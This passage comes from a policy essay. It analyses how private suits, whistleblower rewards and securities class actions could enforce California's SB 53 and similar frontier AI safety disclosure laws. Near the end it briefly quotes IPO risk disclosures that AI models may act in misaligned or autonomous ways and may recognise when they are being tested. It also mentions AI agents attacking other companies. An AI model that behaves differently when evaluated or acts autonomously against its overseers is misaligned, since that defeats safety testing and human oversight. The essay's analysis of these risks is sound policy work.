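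The study's sample is small, the companies described their own conduct, and large brands may respond differently from the small firms that receive many of the notices. The study is still evidence against the claim that the law only produces labels. Claudia Polsky and Megan Schwarzman likewise argue in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* that the law's main benefit comes from changes that shoppers don't see.

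Some companies may have replaced one harmful chemical with another. The Hill reports that they rarely assessed the safety of substitutes beyond avoiding listed chemicals. Bisphenol S (BPS), a common replacement for bisphenol A (BPA), is now listed too. Almost a fifth of the notices in 2025 concerned BPS, mostly in receipt paper and labels, and two enforcers have sued hundreds of companies over it (Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026*).

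*Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, an earlier paper by the team behind the interview study, used samples from a national health survey to compare the levels of listed chemicals in people's bodies before and after California listed them. Exposure fell across the country after listing, according to Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S*. National rules and publicity could have caused part of that decline. Some of the research money came from payments that private enforcers had obtained in Proposition 65 settlements, which gives the researchers' institute a stake in the system.

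The argument about public resources is stronger. The summary lists the attorney general's office as a party to one of the 829 settlements in 2018. California's Department of Justice said it would need eight staff to enforce SB 53 against a handful of developers, so it couldn't have replaced Proposition 65's private enforcers without a far larger budget.

### A Proposition 65 for frontier AI frameworks

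If California let anyone seek SB 53's penalties after 60 days' notice, a missing framework would make an easy case. A watchdog such as the Midas Project could confirm in minutes that a large developer had not published one, and the watchdog's lawyer could sign the certificate of merit without much expert help. The attorney general would receive a finished complaint and could sue, write to the company or let the watchdog proceed.

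The enforcer's reward would depend on how the law counted violations. At Proposition 65's daily rate, a framework that was 200 days late would cost the developer at most $500,000, of which the enforcer would keep $125,000. The penalty could not reach SB 53's maximum of $1 million for one violation until the framework was 400 days late.

Proving that a framework is false is harder, because the enforcer can't see the tests. Proposition 65 handles a similar problem by making the company prove that an exposure was safe once the enforcer has shown that it occurred. An AI law could likewise make a developer prove that it ran a test if its framework promised the test and its transparency report didn't mention the results. A company that kept its records could do this easily, and a judge could review them privately, as Proposition 65 already allows for the evidence behind a certificate.

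The rule would also give developers a reason to fill transparency reports with minor results, much as businesses put warnings on safe products, and to promise fewer tests in their frameworks. Since "any person" includes a competitor, one developer could use a notice to try to obtain another's testing records.

Private enforcers would still have less effect on a skipped test than on a missing document. Take the hypothetical developer that saves $2 million by skipping an assessment. Assume that citizen suits raise its chance of being sued to 40 percent, and that it loses half of such cases. Losing costs $1 million in penalties and $1 million for the enforcer's lawyers, while its own defence costs $1.5 million either way. The expected cost is

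0.4 × (0.5 × $2 million + $1.5 million) = $1 million.

That is nearly ten times the $105,000 the developer faces when only the attorney general can sue, but half of what it saves. Legal bills make up $800,000 of the total. A higher penalty would be a more precise deterrent than legal bills, because a company that obeyed the law would rarely pay a penalty but would have to pay for its defence whenever someone sued it by mistake.

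The settlement mills would find few suitable targets under the frontier AI laws. They depend on small defendants that can't afford a trial, and these laws penalize only the largest developers. A $20,000 settlement would be trivial for such a developer, but the developer could also afford to contest a weak claim if it feared that settling would attract more.

### Citizen suits that pay the government

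Federal environmental laws also allow citizen suits, but without giving plaintiffs a share of the penalties. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, citizens can sue a polluter after 60 days' notice, and any penalties go to the US Treasury. The court can award the winner legal fees, so lawyers still have an incentive to bring cases. The Proposition 65 data suggest that these fees are a larger incentive than a share of the penalties.

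*Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a case about a disclosure law, exposed the weakness of this design. A Chicago manufacturer had failed for years to file required reports on its toxic chemicals. It filed them all after an environmental group sent notice, and the group then sued for penalties over the delay. The US Supreme Court dismissed the case for lack of standing, because penalties paid to the Treasury wouldn't remedy any harm the group had suffered and no violation was continuing.

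An AI developer in the same position could leave its framework unpublished until it received a notice, then publish it within the 60 days. California's courts don't have to follow the federal standing rule, so a state law could allow penalties for the period before the developer complied. The law would need to authorize them explicitly, or a developer would argue that the notice period was meant to let it comply without penalty.

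### Whistleblower suits in the government's name

The federal False Claims Act lets a private person, often an employee, sue a company that defrauds the government. She files the complaint under seal, so the company doesn't learn of it while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over. The company can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the department takes over the case, and 25 to 30 percent if she wins without it.

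The department joins only about one case in four, and those cases have historically produced most of the money. It may choose the strongest cases, or its support may make them strong. David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, studied this kind of oversight in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (2013), using data on thousands of whistleblower suits. His *Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers* (also 2013) examined proposals to let agencies in other fields block weak private suits and help strong ones, and found little theory or evidence on how well such a power would work.

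The more control a state attorney general has over private suits, the more politics can affect enforcement. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the Justice Department can join a case it had previously declined and ask a judge to dismiss it, even if the whistleblower objects. A state attorney general with the same power could end a suit against a developer that the governor wanted to keep in the state. Proposition 65 gives the attorney general less control, because the office can stop a private enforcer only by bringing the case itself. An understaffed office might also decline a good case, so a judge shouldn't treat the refusal as much evidence against it.

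The False Claims Act could already apply to some false frameworks. If a developer sold its model to a federal agency and lied about its safety tests, an employee could sue, provided the lie was important enough to affect the government's decision to pay. California has a similar act for state contracts. Neither act would cover a false framework from a developer that sold nothing to the government, or a missing framework unless the contract required one.

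California could cover those breaches only by letting an employee sue for SB 53's penalty on the state's behalf. Filing under seal would suit AI cases because the attorney general could examine test records before they became public. A 30 percent share of one maximum penalty would be $300,000, which may not persuade an engineer with valuable company shares to risk her career. SB 53's protection against retaliation would reduce that risk, and a penalty that rose with revenue would increase the reward.

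California's Private Attorneys General Act of 2004 lets workers collect state penalties for employment violations if they first notify a state agency and share the money with the state. In *Iskanian v. CLS Transportation* (2014), the California Supreme Court held that employers can't make workers sign away this right, because the worker represents the state. By the same reasoning, an AI company's arbitration clause probably couldn't stop a subscriber from pursuing a penalty owed to the public.

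A simpler option is to pay for information and leave the lawsuit to the state. Under California's hazardous materials rules, an informant receives 10 percent of the resulting civil penalty, up to $5,000, according to Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 25516*. That might be enough to reward a warehouse worker for a phone call, but it would do almost nothing for someone who could lose a job at a frontier developer.

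### Injunctions only, or time to cure

A legislature could instead let private plaintiffs seek court orders but not damages. The Americans with Disabilities Act does this for inaccessible shops and restaurants, and lets winning plaintiffs recover legal fees. Lawyers have filed thousands of nearly identical suits under it each year, so removing damages doesn't prevent mass litigation where there are many possible defendants.

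An injunction is close to a complete remedy for a missing framework, because a judge can order the developer to publish the document and anyone can check whether it has. It would also fill a gap in SB 53, which doesn't mention injunctions even for the attorney general. An injunction is less effective against a false framework, because a correction doesn't help people who relied on the original, and an order to run a skipped test may arrive after the model's release. A developer that expected only an injunction would also have little reason to comply before a court ordered it to. The prospect of paying the plaintiff's legal fees would add some pressure, since California courts can award them when a suit prompts a company to change its conduct before judgment, as long as the plaintiff tried to settle before suing.

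Giving companies time to fix a violation protects them from suits over honest oversights. Since 2013, Proposition 65 has given businesses 14 days to fix four kinds of missing warning, and a company that follows the procedure doesn't have to pay the enforcer's legal fees. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act requires consumers to give 30 days' notice before claiming damages but lets them seek an injunction immediately.

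A 14-day cure period in an AI disclosure law would work for a developer that forgot to post a document. It would be too generous to a developer that knowingly published a false one, because correcting the text would remove the penalty. A law could limit the cure to the first late or incomplete document and exclude false statements.

### Proposals for AI laws

The legislative history of the frontier AI laws includes parts of these designs but no citizen suit. SB 53's July 2025 draft included a 30-day cure period for minor violations, but only the attorney general could have sued afterwards. Texas's general AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies 60 days to cure before its attorney general can sue. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as first passed also gave outsiders no way to seek penalties.

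The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give whistleblowers a share of the fines for smuggling advanced AI chips. The bill concerns export controls rather than safety disclosures, and its fines can be much larger than those under SB 53.

New York is closest to having the procedures for a citizen suit. Its new office in the Department of Financial Services will accept reports of safety incidents from the public. If the legislature let people sue when the state took no action within 60 days of their report, the report could serve as the notice. Legislators would first have to amend the RAISE Act, which expressly bars private suits.

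## Securities class actions over what AI companies tell investors

No frontier AI disclosure law lets the public sue over a false safety statement, but federal securities law lets investors sue if a false statement cost them money. They don't have to show that the company broke SB 53. Four of the five developers in the nonprofits' lawsuit are now publicly traded. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta have been for years, SpaceX went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November. OpenAI is still private.

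### Rule 10b-5 and Section 11

Most securities class actions rely on Rule 10b-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942 under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule bans misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It doesn't mention private suits, but federal judges began allowing them in 1946, when courts readily inferred private rights to sue. If the question were new today, judges would probably refuse to allow them under *Alexander v. Sandoval*.

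An investor must prove six things:

1. The company made a false or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would consider important.
2. It did so intentionally or with severe recklessness.
3. The statement was connected with the purchase or sale of shares.
4. The investor relied on it.
5. The investor lost money.
6. The falsehood caused the loss, usually because the share price fell when the truth came out.

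In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court let plaintiffs presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements, and that anyone who bought at that price therefore relied on them indirectly. Without this presumption, class actions would be almost impossible, because every investor would have to show that she had read the statement. A shareholder who has never heard of a frontier AI framework can therefore sue over a false one, while a ChatGPT subscriber suing under California's Unfair Competition Law has to show that the false claim influenced her.

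Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter. It covers the registration statement, which a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. If the statement contains an important falsehood, the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated carefully.

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
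|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any public statement likely to influence investors | The registration statement |
| Company's state of mind | Intent or severe recklessness | Irrelevant |
| Who can sue | People who bought or sold at a distorted price | People who can trace their shares to that registration statement |
| Cause of the loss | The investor must prove it | The company can reduce damages by proving another cause |
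| Deadline | Two years after discovery, five after the violation | One year after discovery, three after the offering |

### The filters Congress added in 1995

Companies complained in the early 1990s that lawyers sued whenever a share price dropped and then settled for less than a defence would cost. Congress responded by passing the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 over President Clinton's veto.

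Under the act, a Rule 10b-5 complaint must identify each misleading statement and give facts that create a "strong inference" of intent. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Plaintiffs normally can't demand the company's records until a judge rules that the complaint is sufficient. The judge chooses who leads the case, and the act favours the investor with the largest loss, often a pension fund, over whoever sued first.

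The act also protects forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, except forecasts made in connection with a company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

The delay in access to records matters most for AI safety. Investors, unlike the attorney general, can't see test records until they have evidence that executives knew a test was skipped. Plaintiffs' lawyers usually get around this by interviewing former employees, but SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover talking to plaintiffs' lawyers. The delay also spares a company that told the truth most of the cost of a mistaken suit. Proposition 65 and the Illinois biometric act protect companies from that cost much less well.

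### From a safety framework to an investor's claim

Suppose a publicly traded developer promises in its framework to test every new model for biological-weapons risk. It then states in its transparency report that the latest model passed. The company actually skipped the test to meet a launch date, and the executive who approved the report knew it. Three months later, a newspaper publishes internal messages about the decision, and the share price falls.

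The report is false and specific enough to matter to investors. The developer wrote it to comply with SB 53, but courts treat a public statement as connected with share trading if investors are likely to rely on it, whoever its intended audience was. The executive's knowledge shows intent, courts can presume reliance under *Basic*, and the fall in the share price after the article is evidence of a loss and its cause. People who bought shares between the report and the article, and still held them when the price fell, could sue as a class.

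Investors and regulators have pursued similar claims over physical safety. Shareholders of Massey Energy, a coal company, obtained a $265 million settlement over its statements about mine safety after an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. The SEC sued the mining company Vale over its statements about its dams, some of them in sustainability reports, before a collapse in Brazil killed 270 people in 2019. Vale paid $55.9 million. Both cases followed deaths, but Rule 10b-5 does not require physical harm, only a financial loss.

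Courts usually dismiss securities suits over vague assurances. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a federal appeals court held that a company's code of ethics expressed aspirations, so its chief executive's misconduct didn't make the code false. SB 53 helps investors because it requires developers to describe their thresholds, tests and mitigations. But developers who fear investor suits have another reason to keep those descriptions general.

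Silence usually isn't enough for a claim either. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that failing to disclose something required by law doesn't violate Rule 10b-5 unless it makes another statement misleading. A developer that publishes no framework, or doesn't report an incident it should have, may break SB 53 without giving investors a claim. Investors also have no claim over a false quarterly summary sent only to California's Office of Emergency Services, because it never reaches the market.

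The largest obstacle to these suits may be showing an effect on the share price. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so news of one skipped test might not move their shares. Anthropic earns its revenue from its models, so its investors have more reason to care about a skipped test.

Under *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), only people who bought or sold securities can bring a private suit under Rule 10b-5. That excludes shareholders who kept their shares because of a false statement, the general public, and companies attacked by a developer's agents. Investors who bought or sold shares in a private company can sue, but without a public market price each has to prove that she personally relied on the statement, which usually rules out a class action. The July attack on Hugging Face couldn't have led to an ordinary securities class action against OpenAI,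 because OpenAI had no public share price.

### Evidence on public and private enforcement

In *What Works in Securities Laws?* (2006), the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer compared 49 countries to find out whether private suits or public regulators do more for investors. They asked lawyers in each country how local law would treat a company selling shares to the public, then scored the country on its disclosure rules, how easily investors could recover losses, and the regulator's formal powers. They compared these scores with measures such as stock-market size, listings and trading. Countries with strong disclosure rules and easier private recovery had larger markets. The regulator's powers made little consistent difference.

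These scores describe the law on paper, so a regulator with wide powers and no staff scores as well as one that uses its powers. The study also compares countries at a single point in time, so it can't rule out that large stock markets lead countries to adopt better laws, rather than better laws leading to larger markets.

Howell Jackson and Mark Roe addressed the staffing problem in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* (2009) by measuring public enforcement through regulators' staff and budgets, adjusted for the size of the country or its economy. Countries that spent more had larger and more active markets. Spending predicted market size and activity about as well as disclosure rules did, and better than the ease of private suits did. Here too, cause and effect are hard to separate, because a large market creates more work for a regulator and often pays for it through fees.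 Regulators also have different duties, so their budgets aren't strictly comparable.

Jackson and Roe's result suggests that merely giving an attorney general the power to enforce a law tells us little about how much enforcement will follow. The SEC spends about $2 billion a year, roughly a thousand times what California's Department of Justice requested for SB 53, although the SEC oversees thousands of companies. But both studies measured the growth of stock markets, not whether companies behaved more safely, so they are weak evidence about who should enforce AI laws.

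In *Reforming the Securities Class Action* (2006), John Coffee criticized private suits on different grounds. Drawing on settlement surveys and other scholars' research, he argued that the company and its insurers pay almost the entire settlement, so shareholders are largely paying themselves. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, and investors bought half of them while a false statement was inflating the price. It settles for $10 on each of those 500 shares, or $5,000, and the lawyers take a quarter. The settlement costs every share $5. An index fund with 100 shares, half of them bought during the false period, receives $375 but bears $500 of the cost, while the executive who lied pays nothing. Coffee wanted lawyers to have stronger incentives to pursue executives personally.

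His argument assumes that most investors hold a broad mix of shares. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic allocated up to 20 percent of its IPO to individual investors. Someone who put her savings into one AI company doesn't pay herself in this way. The essay also doesn't measure how much the fear of a suit deters executives, who may lose their jobs even if insurers pay. That fear is weaker at a company whose founders can't be outvoted. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes through a single share, and National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026) puts the controlling block at SpaceX at 85.1 percent.

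### Filings, dismissals and settlements in 2026

Plaintiffs filed 121 securities class actions in the first half of 2026, up from 93 in the previous six months, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026). Law360's *Midyear Trends, Takeaways as Securities Class Actions Surge* (2026) reports that the consultancy NERA counted 118 in federal court. At that pace, about 4.4 percent of the companies on the two main American exchanges would face a suit in 2026.

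AI-related suits rose from 7 in 2023 to 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, with another 15 in the first half of 2026. All of the 2026 suits used Section 10(b), and one also used Section 11. Seven concerned the development of AI models and five concerned data centres. Four law firms filed 12 of them. The 15 suits made up 13 percent of the main category of suits but 73 percent of the total fall in market value at the end of the periods covered. Cornerstone Research warns against treating those falls as damages, because prices also drop for reasons unrelated to the alleged fraud.

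The consultancy sorts these suits by the part of the AI business involved and has no category for safety. It also found no suits about data breaches or security flaws for the first time since 2016.

Brien, De Jarnette and colleagues, in *Securities Class Action Trends*, compare how cases ended.

| First half of 2026 | Dismissals | Settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 56 | 39 |
| Median time from filing | 1.5 years | 3.7 years |
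| Median payment | None | $20 million |

About two in five of these cases seem to have ended in a payment, but this is a rough estimate because the dismissal count comes from NERA and the number and value of settlements come from Cornerstone. The median settlement was 20 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. In section 10(b) cases, the median settlement was 5.4 percent of the losses estimated using plaintiffs' methods.

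These figures allow a rough calculation for the hypothetical developer that saves $2 million by skipping a promised assessment. Suppose it is listed and falsely reports that it ran the assessment, and that investors lose $2 billion when the truth emerges. A settlement at 5.4 percent of losses would cost $108 million. With a 40 percent chance of paying a settlement and a $5 million defence, running the assessment becomes cheaper than skipping it once the chance of exposure and suit passes about 4 percent. Very large cases tend to settle for a smaller share, and at 2 percent of losses the threshold is about 9.5 percent. Under SB 53 alone, the threshold for a single violation was about 95 percent. But if the share price doesn't move, investors have no claim and this deterrent disappears.

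A class action can also fail because investors can't show how they would calculate their losses. In July 2026, a federal appeals court reversed an order that had let Boeing's shareholders sue as a class. They accuse Boeing of overstating its commitment to aircraft safety before a panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024. The court held that the shareholders hadn't explained how they would calculate how much the statements had inflated the share price on any given day. Investors in an AI developer would have the same trouble calculating the daily effect of a false claim about testing a model for biological-weapons risks.

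Few securities class actions reach a jury. Three did in the first half of 2026, the first such trials since 2024. The defendants won two of them, one against Exxon and one about a vaccine maker. In the third, a jury found Elon Musk liable for false or misleading statements about fake accounts on Twitter. That verdict imposed the kind of personal accountability Coffee wanted, but such verdicts are rare.

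### The developers' share offerings

| Developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | Listed since 2004 |
| Meta | Listed since 2012 |
| SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026 | Listed since June 2026, raising $75 billion at $135 a share |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 19, 2026, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share |
| OpenAI | Private, with an offering expected in the first half of 2027 |

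OpenAI filed confidentially for an offering in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). In September, Sam Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). The company has meanwhile lowered its private fundraising target to at most $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

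Anthropic published its registration statement in late October. It added third-quarter results on November 2 and set a price range on November 10, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Anthropic's IPO filing has about 94 pages of risk factors. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes a warning that the company's models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". An earlier draft that leaked to the press described models' awareness of being tested as a "significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also told investors it makes judgement calls about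 whether a model is safe to release and can't guarantee that its safeguards will work.

On state law, the same report gives only a general warning that AI rules are changing quickly in many jurisdictions, which makes development and deployment uncertain. Investors have less reason to worry about SB 53's penalty than about customers leaving if the company is found to have broken its own safety commitments.

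These warnings also protect Anthropic, because an investor can hardly claim that the company hid a danger it described at length. As under Proposition 65, companies have an incentive to warn of everything because doing so makes them harder to sue. But warnings don't protect a company that describes something as a possibility after it has already happened. Alphabet warned investors of security risks without disclosing a flaw that had exposed users' data on Google+. A federal appeals court let the investors' suit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later paid $350 million to settle.

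A different appeals court was less receptive in May 2026 and dismissed a suit against the clothing retailer Gap over a warning about unsold stock. The court distinguished risks that every company in an industry faces from specific events. An AI agent breaking into another company's computers is much closer to a specific event. Anthropic reduced its exposure by citing recent cybersecurity incidents in the filing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

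Executives' promises carry more risk of investor lawsuits than warnings do. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, and that the company wouldn't bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. If the company later released a model before finishing its safety tests, investors could quote Amodei's promise. Anthropic could answer that it had meant to keep the promise, and a broken promise is normally fraud only if the speaker never meant to keep it.

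Section 11 would be easier to use against a false statement in the filing itself, but only some shareholders could use it. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that investors must trace their shares to the registration statement they challenge. Anthropic let non-founder employees sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day of trading, so their shares probably mixed with the 980 million sold in the offering. Investors who bought in the offering at $83 can trace their shares, but those who bought on the exchange that afternoon probably can't.

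Section 11 also caps the purchase price used to calculate losses at the offering price. Someone who bought at $111.50 and saw the price fall to $90 would recover nothing, even if she could trace her shares. If the price fell to $60, the loss on 980 million shares would be about $22.5 billion before any deduction for losses with other causes.

No investor appears to have sued a frontier developer over its statements about catastrophic risk by early December 2026. Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks, and its shares rose more than 34 percent on the first day. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes the closest case, a November suit against Alphabet's directors. The plaintiffs allege that the board ignored signs that the company was misleading the public and training AI unlawfully on creative works, images and voiceprints. The suit is derivative,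 meaning that shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. Because it concerns copyright and biometric privacy, it offers little guidance on how a court would treat a safety framework.

### The SEC's arbitration policy and SpaceX

For decades, the SEC discouraged companies from going public if they required investors to arbitrate their claims. Covington's *The SEC's Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* (2025) traces that position to a section of the Securities Act of 1933 that voids agreements to waive investors' rights. In September 2025, the SEC announced in *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements* (2025) that such a requirement would no longer affect its decision to let an offering proceed, as long as the company disclosed it.

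The SEC relied on two Supreme Court decisions from the late 1980s that sent customers' claims against their stockbrokers to arbitration. It also cited *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), in which the court enforced individual arbitration of antitrust claims even though pursuing each one would cost more than the plaintiff could recover. The SEC took no position on whether arbitration was good for investors and acknowledged that it could deter or prevent some of them from suing.

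SpaceX was the first major company to use the policy, according to Mondaq's *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer*, and is the only frontier developer known to have done so. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* explains that the company's bylaws send most shareholder claims to the Texas Business Court. A Section 11 claim would normally stay there. Only federal courts can hear a Rule 10b-5 claim, so the Texas court would have to reject it. Once that ruling was final, the claim would go to arbitration in Houston. Shareholders may not bring class actions in either place, although SpaceX may combine their claims.

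The ban on class actions matters more than the choice of forum. A pension fund that lost $50 million might arbitrate alone, but a small shareholder, like a ChatGPT subscriber, has too little at stake to do so. Federal arbitration law protects the ban on class actions in arbitration but may not protect the ban on them in the Texas court. *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that lawyers expect challenges to the whole scheme and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

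Anthropic would find it harder to follow SpaceX in requiring shareholders to arbitrate because Anthropic is a Delaware corporation. Delaware requires companies to let shareholders sue in at least one court in the state, which effectively rules out mandatory arbitration, according to Mondaq's *SEC Issues Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions*. Federal arbitration law might override that requirement, but the SEC declined to say whether it does.

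SpaceX's bylaws bind its shareholders and don't stop public officials from suing. The SEC can still bring a fraud case, though its priorities change with the president who appoints its commissioners. New York's attorney general can also sue under the Martin Act, a 1921 state law against securities fraud that doesn't require proof of intent and that private investors can't use. The office could therefore seek far more than the RAISE Act's $1 million, including repayment of investors' losses, from a developer that misled investors about safety. It would still have to prove that the misleading statement mattered to investors. In 2019, a New York judge rejected the office's Martin Act case against Exxon over its accounting for climate regulation because the state hadn't shown that a reasonable investor would have been misled.
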